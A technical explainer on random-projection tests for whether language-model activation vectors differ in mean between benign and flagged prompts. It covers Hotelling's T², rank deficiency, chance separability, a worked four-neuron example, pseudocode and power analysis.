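# Random-projection tests for differences in neural activations between groups of prompts

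## Comparing two groups of prompts when neurons outnumber prompts

A random-projection test is a statistical test of whether two groups of measurements have the same average. It suits data with few measurements, each a long list of numbers. Statisticians developed these tests around 2010 for gene-expression data, where a laboratory may have readings for thousands of genes from a few dozen patients. Language models produce data of the same shape. One layer of a mid-sized model has about four thousand numbers for each prompt, and a researcher comparing harmless prompts with suspicious ones may have only fifty or a hundred of each.

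People who monitor language models want to know whether a model's internal state differs between a set of benign prompts and a set of *flagged prompts*, which a filter, a classifier or a person has marked as suspicious or harmful, by more than chance would produce. The standard test for this, Hotelling's T², dates from 1931, but it requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse when the number of activations per prompt exceeds the number of prompts. A random-projection test first compresses each prompt's activations at random to a few numbers, then applies Hotelling's test to those numbers.

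### From a prompt to an activation vector

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its results to a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that the model keeps for each token. An *activation vector* is the list of p numbers that one layer produces for one prompt, either at a stated token position or averaged over tokens. Its coordinates may be dimensions of the residual stream or neurons in the strict sense, which are units inside a layer whose outputs feed into that stream. People often call both "neurons", which is usually harmless, but the difference matters later.

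Recording activations requires choosing a layer and a token position. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, uses the residual stream at layer 31, where p = 4,096, at the fifth token from the end. This is the last token of the user's message, because a few formatting tokens follow it. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses the last token in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, at a layer about two thirds of the way through each model, where malicious and benign prompts are easiest to separate with a linear rule.

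Researchers often use late tokens because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only a late position can reflect the whole prompt. In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared token choices in Llama-3.1-8B. The gap between harmful and benign prompts along a fitted direction peaked at 7.32 standard deviations with the final token, 2.89 with the average over all tokens and 0.24 with the first token.

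Two sensible recipes can find the difference between groups in different directions. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared the last token with a vector of each coordinate's maximum over the tokens. Both recipes gave a direction that separated harmful from benign prompts very well, but in the same layer of the same model the two directions were about 73° apart. A difference between groups is therefore always relative to a recipe, and the researcher should fix the recipe before testing. Trying 32 layers and reporting the one with the widest gap amounts to running 32 tests. Llorente-Saguer avoided this by choosing the layer on a separate set of prompts.

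Once the recipe for turning a prompt into a vector is fixed, the n₁ benign prompts give a sample of n₁ vectors, X₁, …, X_{n₁}, and the n₂ flagged prompts give a second sample, Y₁, …, Y_{n₂}.

### What a test of means does

Each sample is drawn from a population, which consists of all the prompts of that kind that the researcher might have collected. The *mean vector* μ₁ is the average activation vector over the benign population, and μ₂ is the average over the flagged one. Their difference, δ = μ₁ − μ₂, is the *mean shift*. The *covariance matrix* Σ is a p × p table that describes how activations scatter around their mean. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries measure how much pairs of coordinates vary together. The variance in the direction of a unit vector w is wᵀΣw. For p = 4,096, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The classical theory assumes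 that both groups share the same Σ and that the activation vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution.

The *null hypothesis* is that μ₁ = μ₂, or δ = 0. A test reduces the data to one number, the statistic, which tends to be large when δ is not zero. The *p-value* (no relation to the dimension p) is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A researcher rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a preset threshold, commonly 0.05. That threshold is the *level* of the test, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. *Power* is the probability of rejecting it when it is false, and depends on the size and direction of the mean shift. If a test has the correct level but almost no power, a failure to reject provides almost no evidence about whether the means differ.

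### Hotelling's T²

For a single neuron, the t-test does the job: divide the difference between the two sample means by its standard error. Harold Hotelling extended this to vectors. In the notation of Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright (2011), in *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection*, with S in place of their symbol for the estimated covariance, the statistic is

$$T^2=\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,(\bar X-\bar Y)^\top S^{-1}(\bar X-\bar Y),$$

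$$S=\frac1n\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n_1}(X_j-\bar X)(X_j-\bar X)^\top+\sum_{j=1}^{n_2}(Y_j-\bar Y)(Y_j-\bar Y)^\top\right],\qquad n=n_1+n_2-2.$$

Here the bars mark sample means, and S is the *pooled* estimate of Σ, which combines the scatter within both groups. S has n degrees of freedom. T² is a squared distance between the two sample means, in units of the estimated covariance.

A two-neuron example shows what the inverse covariance matrix does. Suppose each neuron has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A shift that raises both by 1 resembles this ordinary variation, while a shift that raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1 does not. Both shifts have squared length 2, but the variance is 1.9 along the first direction and 0.1 along the second, so the squared distances in covariance units are 2/1.9, about 1.05, and 2/0.1 = 20. A test that looked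 at each neuron separately would miss this difference, because each neuron shifts by the same amount in both cases.

If we project all the activation vectors onto a direction w, we get one number per vector and can compute an ordinary t statistic from those numbers. T² is the largest squared t that any choice of w can produce. Hotelling's test therefore searches over every direction, and it sets its threshold high enough to account for that search.

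When p ≤ n and the data are normal, theory gives that threshold exactly. Under the null hypothesis,

$$\frac{n-p+1}{np}\,T^2\sim F_{p,\;n-p+1},$$

where F is the standard distribution for ratios of variances, here with p and n − p + 1 degrees of freedom. (A footnote in Lopes and colleagues' paper prints n − p − 1, a misprint.) The unknown Σ does not appear, so the researcher needs no information about it to get the level right. With 50 prompts per group and p = 10, n is 98, and the test at level 0.05 rejects when T² exceeds roughly 21.

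The exact level survives as p climbs towards n, but the power does not. Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, derived the power for large samples in which p/n approaches a constant y between 0 and 1. If κ is the share of the prompts in the first group, α the level, z_α the normal distribution's upper α-point and Φ its cumulative distribution function, the power is approximately

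$$\Phi\!\left(-z_\alpha+\kappa(1-\kappa)\sqrt{\frac{n(1-y)}{2y}}\;\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta\right).$$

The factor 1 − y approaches zero as p approaches n, and the power falls towards α, the power of a test that rejects at random with probability α.

The cause is S, whose estimated variances differ between directions even when the true variance is 1 in every direction. The ratio of the largest estimate to the smallest approaches ((1 + √y)/(1 − √y))², which is about 1.5 when y is 0.01, 3.7 when y is 0.1, and 3,039 when y is 0.93. Inverting S turns very small estimates into very large weights, so T² depends mostly on directions in which the sample happened to show too little variance.

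Bai and Saranadasa also simulated this case, with normal samples of 25 and 20 vectors, p = 40 and level 0.05. In one setting, T² detected a mean shift in 12.9% of 1,000 runs, while their test, which doesn't invert the covariance matrix, detected it in 89.0%. With the same sample sizes but p = 4, T² detected a shift in 65.1% of runs, even though that shift was less than a third as large, measured by δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

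### Why the inverse disappears

T² is undefined when p > n. S is a sum of one term per prompt, and each term adds variance only along the direction of that prompt's deviation from its group's sample mean. A group of fifty prompts has fifty deviations, but they sum to zero, so the last one is determined by the other forty-nine and adds no new direction. Two groups of fifty therefore cover at most 49 + 49 = 98 directions. In general, the rank of S, the number of independent directions in which it has variance, is at most (n₁ − 1) + (n₂ − 1) = n.

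With p = 4,096, that leaves at least 3,998 independent directions in which S has zero variance. Inverting S would require dividing by the variance in each of these directions, which is impossible. Numerical software does not always report the problem, because rounding can turn an exact zero into a number like 10⁻¹⁷. A library routine may then return an "inverse" with huge entries and a meaningless T².

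Collecting more prompts is a slow solution. With 4,096 coordinates, S is invertible only if there are at least 4,098 prompts, and by Bai and Saranadasa's formula the test has hardly any power at that minimum. Llorente-Saguer used 100 prompts per class to fit directions, which gives n = 198. Lee and colleagues recorded 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts, a large collection for this kind of work, but n = 998 is still less than a quarter of the 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream.

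### Too few prompts, or too little variance

So far, the problem has been too few prompts. Σ may have positive variance in every direction even though S has no inverse. In that case, S has zero variance in some directions only because the sample is small, and more prompts would make those variances positive.

If Σ itself is *rank-deficient*, with zero variance in some directions, no number of prompts will make S invertible. Dead neurons, which never activate, are the plainest example, since each contributes a coordinate that is always zero. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and diverse collection of text. *Aurora* (2026) documents many dead neurons in the early layers of a newer open-weight model, Rnj-1, but consistently fewer than 0.1% in each layer beyond the tenth.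 More than 99% of the dead neurons were dead on every dataset tested, from mathematics and code to ordinary prose, so this looks like a property of the network rather than of the prompts. Inactivity on only a hundred prompts is weaker evidence that a neuron is dead, because it may respond to something rare that those prompts did not contain. Dead neurons cause this problem only if the recorded activations come from individual neurons. The residual stream mixes the outputs of many units, so a dead neuron does not leave a dead coordinate there.

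Layer normalisation, a step in many networks, can have the same effect. It begins by subtracting the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) explains that this projects every vector onto the hyperplane on which the coordinates sum to zero. The last coordinate therefore follows from the other p − 1, and Σ has no variance along the vector of all ones. The learned rescaling that comes afterwards tilts the hyperplane, but the vectors still lie on a hyperplane. Llama and many other current models use RMSNorm, a variant that *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) compares with layer normalisation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and only fixes the vector's length. Points on a sphere can still vary in every direction, so RMSNorm does not reduce the rank of Σ. Neither method constrains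 a residual stream that the researcher reads before the normalising step.

Researchers can easily fix rank deficiency caused by dead neurons or layer normalisation by deleting the dead coordinates, or the same coordinate from every layer-normalised vector. This loses no information about the mean shift. A dead neuron has mean zero in both groups, and the layer-normalised vectors of both groups lie on the same hyperplane, so the group means don't differ in the directions where the activations have no variance.

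Harder to deal with is a Σ that has an inverse on paper but holds nearly all its variance in a few directions. The *effective dimension* measures this:

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)^2}{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F^2},$$

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances and ‖Σ‖_F² the sum of the squares of all the entries. The ratio equals p when every direction has the same variance, and 1 when a single direction has all of it. If ten directions out of 4,096 have variance 1,000 and the others have variance 1, it comes to about 20.

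Published figures for the effective dimension of prompt activations are hard to find. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, reporting *intrinsic* dimensions of 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6 for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning prompts at one layer. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a possibly curved surface, whereas effective dimension measures how evenly variance is spread over directions. Still, an intrinsic dimension of a few dozen in a space of thousands of dimensions suggests that the variance is spread very unevenly.

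Given enough prompts, T² handles uneven variance well because it rescales each direction by its own variance. With a hundred prompts, S captures the few high-variance directions tolerably but the thousands of low-variance ones hardly at all, and the mean shift may lie mostly among the latter. In Llorente-Saguer's twelve small models, the angle between the direction from benign to harmful activations and the direction in which benign activations vary most averaged 82°. This is somewhat closer than chance, since two random directions in a thousand-dimensional space typically lie within a few degrees of a right angle, but only about 2% of the shift's squared length falls along the direction of greatest variance.

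### Separation by chance

When p exceeds the number of prompts, some direction almost always separates the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are arbitrary. A researcher who can't use T² therefore can't conclude that the groups differ just from finding such a direction.

Hotelling's search over directions includes some along which S has zero variance but the two sample means differ. Projecting the data onto one of these directions gives every benign prompt one value and every flagged prompt another. The t statistic is then infinite, because the means differ and there is no spread within either group. *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination* (Ahn and Marron, 2010) studies these projections and identifies, among the infinitely many directions with this property, the one that puts the two values farthest apart.

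The labels can be arbitrary. Let m be the total number of prompts, each with a target of +1 or −1. Finding a w whose product with each activation vector equals that prompt's target means solving m linear equations in p unknowns. If the m vectors are linearly independent, as they almost always are when m ≤ p and the coordinates vary freely, a solution exists for every choice of targets, including random ones.

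Thomas Cover counted the possibilities in 1965. By the formula that Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves by induction, the number of ways to split m points in general position with a hyperplane through the origin is

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\binom{m-1}{i}.$$

For m ≤ p this is 2ᵐ, which is every possible labelling. At m = 2p it is exactly half of them. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) gives the corresponding limit for large data sets. If the labels are unrelated to the features, the probability that the groups are separable approaches 1 when the ratio of dimensions to data points is above one half, and 0 when it is below. For 4,096 coordinates, the threshold is about 8,000 prompts. The groups can therefore still be separable by chance well into the range where S has an inverse.

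In *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) drew two samples of 50 from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. When projected onto the classifier's direction, the samples formed two well-separated clumps. They then shuffled the labels and retrained the classifier, and the shuffled groups separated about as well. The original separation was unremarkable compared with those from a hundred such shuffles, so the test correctly found no evidence of a difference.

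A classifier that separates the prompts it was fitted to may not separate new ones. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, gave random labels to 1,000 activation vectors and trained a linear classifier at each layer of three models. Average accuracy on held-out vectors was between 0.47 and 0.49, and no layer of any model exceeded 0.53. The same kind of classifier reached at least 0.99 when the labels marked whether the model had received the image. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes from earlier work on such classifiers that their accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a declared control, such as a run with randomised labels.

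A direction can separate the two groups by chance because the researcher fits it to the same labels used to test it. Testing on held-out prompts avoids this reuse but leaves fewer prompts for fitting, and shuffling the labels requires repeating the fit many times. A random projection involves no fitting, because the researcher draws its directions independently of the data.

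## The test with one random projection

Lopes and colleagues propose a test that uses a single random projection. Its level stays exact for normal data, however large p is, but the projection removes part of the mean shift.

### The procedure

The researcher first chooses k, a whole number from 1 to the smaller of n and p. Lopes and colleagues recommend half of n, rounded down, based on a power calculation. The test then has four steps.

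1. Draw a k × p matrix P whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, without using the data.
2. Multiply every activation vector by P. A benign vector X_j of p numbers becomes PX_j, which has k numbers, and a flagged vector Y_j becomes PY_j.
3. Compute Hotelling's statistic from the projected vectors:

$$T_k^2=\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,\big[P(\bar X-\bar Y)\big]^\top\big(PSP^\top\big)^{-1}\big[P(\bar X-\bar Y)\big].$$

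4. Reject the null hypothesis at level α if

$$T_k^2\;\ge\;\frac{kn}{n-k+1}\,F^{\,1-\alpha}_{k,\;n-k+1},$$

where the last factor is the value that an F variable with k and n − k + 1 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α.

Each row of P is a list of p random weights, so each projected number is a weighted sum of all the neurons' activations. With 50 prompts per group, n is 98 and the recommended k is 49, so the projection reduces each prompt from 4,096 numbers to 49. The threshold at level 0.05 is about 154. T_k² averages about 100 even when the null hypothesis is true, so a value that would be very large for an ordinary t statistic may be unremarkable here.

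Multiplying P by a nonzero constant leaves T_k² unchanged because the constant cancels. Replacing the rows of P with any k linearly independent combinations of them also leaves it unchanged, so T_k² depends only on the k-dimensional subspace that the rows span. *RAPTT* (Srivastava, Li and Ruppert, 2014) requires the rows to be perpendicular and of length 1. If such a matrix is drawn uniformly at random, the test is the same as with a Gaussian matrix, whose rows also span a uniformly random subspace.

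### A four-dimensional example

Suppose a network layer has four neurons and the researcher has two prompts per group:

- benign: X₁ = (1, 0, 2, 1) and X₂ = (3, 0, 0, 1), with mean (2, 0, 1, 1);
- flagged: Y₁ = (0, 1, 1, 0) and Y₂ = (0, 3, 1, 2), with mean (0, 2, 1, 1).

Here n = 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. The benign vectors deviate from their mean by (1, 0, −1, 0) in one direction or the other, and the flagged ones by (0, 1, 0, 1). The pooled covariance is therefore

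$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1&0\\0&1&0&1\\-1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The third row of S is the negative of the first, and the fourth row repeats the second. S has rank 2 and no inverse, so the ordinary T² does not exist.

With k = 1, P is a single row of four weights. A real random draw would look like (0.31, −1.22, 0.75, 0.08), but this example uses two vectors with rounder numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

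The first projection, (1, −1, 0, 0), sends the benign prompts to 1 and 3 and the flagged ones to −1 and −3. The projected means are 2 and −2, so the gap is 4. The projected covariance PSPᵀ is a single number, 2, and n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) is 1, so T² = 16/2 = 8. Under the null hypothesis, this statistic follows an F distribution with 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. T² would have to reach 18.5 to reject the null hypothesis at level 0.05.

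The second stand-in, (0, 0, 1, 1), projects the benign prompts to 3 and 1 and the flagged prompts to 1 and 3. Both groups have a mean of 2, so T² = 0 and the p-value is 1.

The two sample means differ by (2, −2, 0, 0), so they differ only in the first two neurons. Projecting onto the first vector takes the difference between those two neurons, while the second vector gives them zero weight. Both calculations are correct, and this kind of disagreement is the main reason for combining many projections.

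### Why the projected covariance has an inverse

With k = 1, the inverse was a division by 2. For larger k, PSPᵀ is a k × k matrix, and it has no inverse exactly when uᵀPSPᵀu = 0 for some list u of k numbers that are not all zero. That product is the sample variance along Pᵀu, a weighted sum of the rows of P. So PSPᵀ has an inverse unless the sample variance is zero along some such weighted sum.

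If p > n and Σ has full rank, the directions without sample variance form a subspace of p − n dimensions. The rows of P span a random subspace of k dimensions, and PSPᵀ has an inverse if the two subspaces meet only at the origin. This happens with probability 1 if their dimensions add up to p or less, which means k ≤ n. In three dimensions, for example, a random line through the origin will not lie in a given plane through the origin. If k > n, the two subspaces must share a direction, just as two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line, and PSPᵀ has no inverse.

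This depends on the weights being random, and the two stand-ins from the example show what can go wrong otherwise. If we stack them as the two rows of a matrix with k = 2, we get

$$PSP^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which has no inverse, although k = n. The sum of the two rows is (1, −1, 1, 1), and this direction sends both benign prompts to 4 and both flagged prompts to 0. Changing the last entry of the second row from 1 to 2 is enough to restore the inverse. T² is then 80, ten times its value with the first row alone, but the p-value has gone up from 0.11 to 0.16. With k = 2 and n = 2, the threshold at level 0.05 is 798.

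*A Random Matrix-Theoretic Approach to Handling Singular Covariance Estimates* (Marzetta, Tucci and Simon, 2010) uses the same method in signal processing. When there are fewer measurements than quantities to measure, the paper compresses the measurements with a random matrix so that the sample covariance becomes invertible. To estimate the full covariance matrix or its inverse, it then expands the result back to full size and averages it over all random matrices. A test of means can skip the expansion and averaging because it needs only the k-dimensional inverse.

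### Why the level is exact

Once P has been drawn, we treat it as fixed. If the benign and flagged activation vectors are normal with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same covariance Σ, their projections are normal with means Pμ₁ and Pμ₂ and the same covariance PΣPᵀ. This is the setting of the classical Hotelling test, with k dimensions instead of p.

Under the null hypothesis, μ₁ = μ₂, so Pμ₁ = Pμ₂, and T_k² has the same F distribution as T² but with k in place of p. The threshold in step 4 comes from that distribution, so the probability of a false rejection is α for every P, and therefore also when averaged over the random draw of P. The distribution does not depend on p, and the argument does not require a large sample.

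In *Random Projection Tests via Cauchy Combination for Two-Sample Mean*, Ouyang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on simulated normal, correlated data with no mean shift. They tried 40 combinations of sample size and dimension, from groups of 10 and 15 up to two groups of 100, and from p = 100 to p = 2,000. At level 0.05, the test rejected in 3.9% to 5.8% of the 2,000 runs for each combination. Each rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so chance alone would produce roughly this spread. With groups of 10 and 15 and p = 2,000, the test rejected in 4.7% of runs, while a test by Cai and colleagues, which takes its threshold from a large-sample approximation, rejected in 27.3%.

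The proof assumes that both groups have the same covariance matrix and that the data are normal. If activations vary more across flagged prompts than across benign ones, so do their projections, and T_k² no longer follows the F distribution exactly. Projection helps with the normality assumption, since a random weighted sum of many coordinates tends to look more normal than the coordinates do.

### Drawing the matrix without looking at the data

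The proof held P fixed and assumed that the activation vectors still had their original normal distribution. This assumption is valid only if P is independent of the activation vectors.

The four-neuron example shows how choosing the matrix from the data can invalidate the test. The vector (1, 0, 1, 0) projects both benign prompts to 3 and both flagged prompts to 1. The groups differ by 2 with no spread within either, so T² is infinite. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) calls this collapse of each group to a single point *complete data piling*. Since such directions exist even for arbitrary labels, a researcher who searched for one would reject the null hypothesis every time.

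Changing the random seed until the result looks good is a subtler version of the same error. About 6% of Gaussian draws would give the four example prompts a p-value below 0.05, so someone who kept redrawing would need about 17 attempts on average to get one, without collecting any new prompts. Fixing the seed before looking at the data and reporting the first result prevents this.

Many analysis scripts also standardise the neurons, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, estimated from the same prompts. Doing this before the projection is equivalent to using a different P that depends on the data, so the proof above does not cover it. It also changes the result. Unlike the classical T², T_k² depends on the neurons' units, because a neuron with large values contributes more to every random sum. A researcher who wants to standardise can estimate the standard deviations from other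 prompts. More generally, any P built from separate prompts is allowed, because it is independent of the prompts being tested.

### What projection does to the mean shift

Each entry of Pδ is a weighted sum of the coordinates of δ, with independent standard normal weights. The k entries are therefore independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance ‖δ‖². If the population means differ, δ is not zero, so Pδ is also nonzero with probability 1 and the projected means differ too.

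Picking k neurons at random would not have this property, although it would be simpler and also give an exact level. Suppose the means differ in ten neurons out of 4,096. A random choice of 49 neurons would miss all ten about 89% of the time, and the test would then reject with probability α, as if there were no difference.

But a shift can survive projection and still be too small to find. What the projected test can detect depends on the *projected signal*,

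$$\Delta_k^2=(P\delta)^\top\big(P\Sigma P^\top\big)^{-1}P\delta,$$

the squared mean shift after projection, in units of the projected true covariance. Lopes and colleagues note that it can never exceed δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, the signal before projection. It is usually far smaller.

To see why, suppose all p neurons are independent with variance 1. Along a random direction w, the squared gap between the means is (wᵀδ)², which averages ‖δ‖². The variance along w is wᵀw, which averages p because every neuron adds noise. One random direction therefore keeps about 1/p of the squared shift, and k of them together keep about k/p. For example, if p = 4,096 and the group means are 6.4 standard deviations apart, the groups barely overlap along the direction of δ. Along a typical random direction, the means are only about 0.1 standard deviations apart, and in all 49 projected dimensions together, about 0.7.

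When the variances are unequal, the loss depends on how δ lies relative to them. Ouyang and colleagues prove that for large k and p, Δ_k² falls, with probability close to 1, roughly between

$$\frac{k}{p}\,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lambda_{\max}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{k}{p}\,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lambda_{\min}},$$

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest variances of the activations in any direction. If those two variances differ by a factor of a thousand, which is plausible for a language model, the bounds are too far apart to predict much.

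Srivastava and colleagues prove that the test's probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis is never below α. At worst, the test is uninformative because it rejects a false null only as often as a true one.

### When Σ itself is rank-deficient

Lopes and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues all assume that Σ has positive variance in every direction. If Σ instead has rank r < p, all the scatter within the groups lies in an r-dimensional subspace. Projection cannot add dimensions of variation, so the projected covariance PΣPᵀ has rank at most r and is still singular when k > r.

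A formula that Srivastava and colleagues use to prove invertibility makes the two possible causes visible. For a given P, with the scale factor written out, the determinant of PSPᵀ has the same distribution as

$$n^{-k}\,\det\!\big(P\Sigma P^\top\big)\prod_{j=1}^{k}\chi^2_{\,n-j+1},$$

where the last factors are independent chi-squared variables with n, n − 1, …, n − k + 1 degrees of freedom. A matrix has an inverse exactly when its determinant is not zero. The chi-squared variables are positive as long as k ≤ n. The other factor, det(PΣPᵀ), depends on the network and the kind of prompt, and it is zero whenever k > r.

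So k must not exceed r. If k ≤ r, then PΣPᵀ is invertible with probability 1, and the proof of the exact level holds even though Σ is not invertible. The test therefore doesn't need Σ to have full rank. A researcher who keeps k at half of n will choose a larger k after collecting more prompts, and the larger k may exceed r even if the earlier one did not.

The output of a single attention head, a component that copies information between token positions, can have too low a rank for the recommended k. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) points out that the matrix through which one head writes has a rank well below the dimension of the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, that rank is at most 128, and the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. With 50 prompts per group, the recommended k is 49, which causes no difficulty. With 500 per group, it is 499, and the projected covariance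 has no inverse because k exceeds the rank.

For a whole layer, the limit is much less likely to matter. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) analysed ten million activation vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The effective rank, a smoothed count of the directions in use, was about 60% of all dimensions (roughly 2,500 directions) for the combined output of the attention heads and about 90% (roughly 3,700) for the residual stream. Effective rank differs from the effective dimension and tends to be larger. These figures are for general text, and activations from prompts written from one template may vary in far fewer directions. In the extreme case, if the researcher records the same token after identical text in every prompt, its activation vector is the same for all of them and r is zero.

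### Noticing the problem numerically

For normal data, the rank of S is the smaller of n and r, with probability 1. A researcher can therefore check the condition before projecting anything. To do this, the researcher subtracts each group's mean from its vectors, stacks the results in a matrix with n₁ + n₂ rows and p columns, and counts the nonzero singular values. If the count is n, any k up to n is safe. If it is less than n, it equals r, and k must not exceed it. The test remains valid after this check because the count is the same for practically every sample and so gives no information about whether the means differ.

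The hard part is deciding which singular values are zero. For a matrix of this size in double-precision arithmetic, software usually treats singular values below about 10⁻¹² times the largest as zero. This threshold is too low for activations, because the network's own rounding errors are much larger.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured these errors by running the same text through three models while changing only the batch size (the number of texts processed together). In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the activation vector at the last prompt token moved by around 1% of its length in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and by about half that in Gemma-3-4B. In 32-bit arithmetic, nearly all the Llama and Qwen vectors were bit-for-bit identical, and the Gemma vectors moved by about 5 × 10⁻⁷ of their length. Storing 16-bit activations in a 32-bit file does not remove the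 error.

Rounding noise adds a little variance in directions that should have none, so a rank-deficient Σ can look as if it had full rank. If the relative error is ε, rounding increases each diagonal entry of PSPᵀ by about ε² times the average squared length of an activation vector. For an error of 1%, the increase is one ten-thousandth of that squared length. Eigenvalues of PSPᵀ near or below this amount reflect rounding noise more than differences between prompts. Recording activations in 32-bit arithmetic reduces the amount by a factor of several hundred million.

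It also helps to compute the smallest eigenvalue of PSPᵀ for increasing k. This eigenvalue always shrinks as k approaches n, but a sudden drop by several orders of magnitude at a k well below n suggests that k has just passed r.

*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) avoids ordinary rank's sensitivity to noise by using the *stable rank*, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is a reasonable summary of how concentrated activations are, but it doesn't determine whether a matrix is invertible. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with singular values 1 and 0.1 is easy to invert, even though its stable rank is 1.01.

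If the researcher misses the problem, some of the k dimensions contain only rounding noise. These dimensions use up degrees of freedom without adding useful information. T_k² also measures differences relative to the variance within groups, which is tiny in these dimensions, so a slight systematic difference in rounding between the groups could produce a rejection. Both groups should therefore go through the model in the same number format, mixed together in the same batches.

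### Pseudocode and cost

The test never needs the p × p matrix S, because the covariance of the projected vectors is already PSPᵀ.

```
input: X (n1 × p), Y (n2 × p), k, alpha, seed     # all fixed in advance

n = n1 + n2 - 2
r = rank of the group-centred data, ignoring rounding noise
stop if k > r                                     # r is at most n

P = k × p matrix of independent N(0,1) numbers, drawn from seed
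U = X Pᵀ                                          # n1 × k
V = Y Pᵀ                                          # n2 × k

d = mean(U) - mean(V)
C = (scatter of U around mean(U)
     + scatter of V around mean(V)) / n           # this is P S Pᵀ

solve C a = d for a                               # no explicit inverse
T2 = n1*n2/(n1+n2) * (d · a)
pvalue = 1 - Fcdf( (n-k+1)/(n*k) * T2, k, n-k+1 )

reject if pvalue <= alpha
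```

The two matrix products with Pᵀ account for most of the computation. They take (n₁ + n₂)kp multiplications, or about 20 million with 100 prompts, k = 49 and p = 4,096. Building C and solving the equations adds a few hundred thousand. By comparison, forming S alone would take about 1.7 billion. When k grows in proportion to n, the total number of operations is of order n²p, as Lopes and colleagues state. The rank check also takes on the order of n²p operations.

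Srivastava and colleagues describe a sparse random matrix in which each neuron contributes to only one of the k sums, which reduces the projection to about 400,000 multiplications. They compared it with a dense one in a version of the test that averages p-values over many projections. With independent neurons of equal variance, p = 200 and a shift in 1% of the coordinates, power was 61.4% with the dense matrix and 48.5% with the sparse one. With p = 1,000, there was no such loss of power. For a single projection, the reduction in multiplications hardly matters, since running an 8-billion-parameter model on one token already takes about 8 billion.

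## How large a difference the test can find

The power of the random-projection test depends on the number of prompts, on k and on the projected signal Δ_k². The signal depends on the mean shift δ, the covariance Σ and the randomly drawn matrix P.

### The signal that survives projection

If we project the activations onto a single direction w, the squared gap between the group means, divided by the variance along w, is (wᵀδ)²/(wᵀΣw). Its largest value over all directions is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, reached at w = Σ⁻¹δ.

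After a random projection, the test can use only directions that are weighted sums of the rows of P, w = Pᵀu for some list u of k weights. The ratio becomes (uᵀPδ)²/(uᵀPΣPᵀu), and its largest value over all u is the projected signal, Δ_k² = δᵀPᵀ(PΣPᵀ)⁻¹Pδ. This signal never exceeds δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, the maximum over all directions. Adding a row to P never lowers Δ_k², because every direction available before is still available.

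For the two neurons with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, a shift δ = (1, −1) gives δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 20. With k = 1, the value after projection is still 20 if the projection is (1, −1), but it is 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). A random projection almost never points exactly along (1, −1), so the value is almost always less than 20.

### The power formula

Lopes and colleagues derive the power for large samples. As before, κ is the share of prompts in the first group, α the level and z_α the normal distribution's upper α-point, and y is now the limit of k/n. If δᵀΣ⁻¹δ shrinks towards zero as n grows, then for almost every sequence of projection matrices the power approaches

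$$\Phi\!\left(-z_\alpha+\kappa(1-\kappa)\sqrt{\frac{n(1-y)}{2y}}\;\Delta_k^2\right).$$

This is Bai and Saranadasa's formula for the classical test, with k in place of p and Δ_k² in place of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

The second term is a signal-to-noise ratio. The test compares (n − k + 1)T_k²/(nk) with an F distribution. Without a mean shift, this quantity averages about 1, with a standard deviation of about √(2/(ny(1 − y))). A mean shift raises the average by about κ(1 − κ)Δ_k²/y. Dividing this increase by the standard deviation gives the second term.

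If Δ_k² is zero, the power is Φ(−z_α) = α. The factor κ(1 − κ) is largest, at 1/4, when the groups are equal in size. With 80 benign prompts and 20 flagged ones it is 0.16, so the same power requires a projected signal about 1.6 times as large as with 50 of each. The factor √((1 − y)/(2y)) reflects the power lost by estimating a k × k covariance matrix from n degrees of freedom, and it falls to zero as k approaches n.

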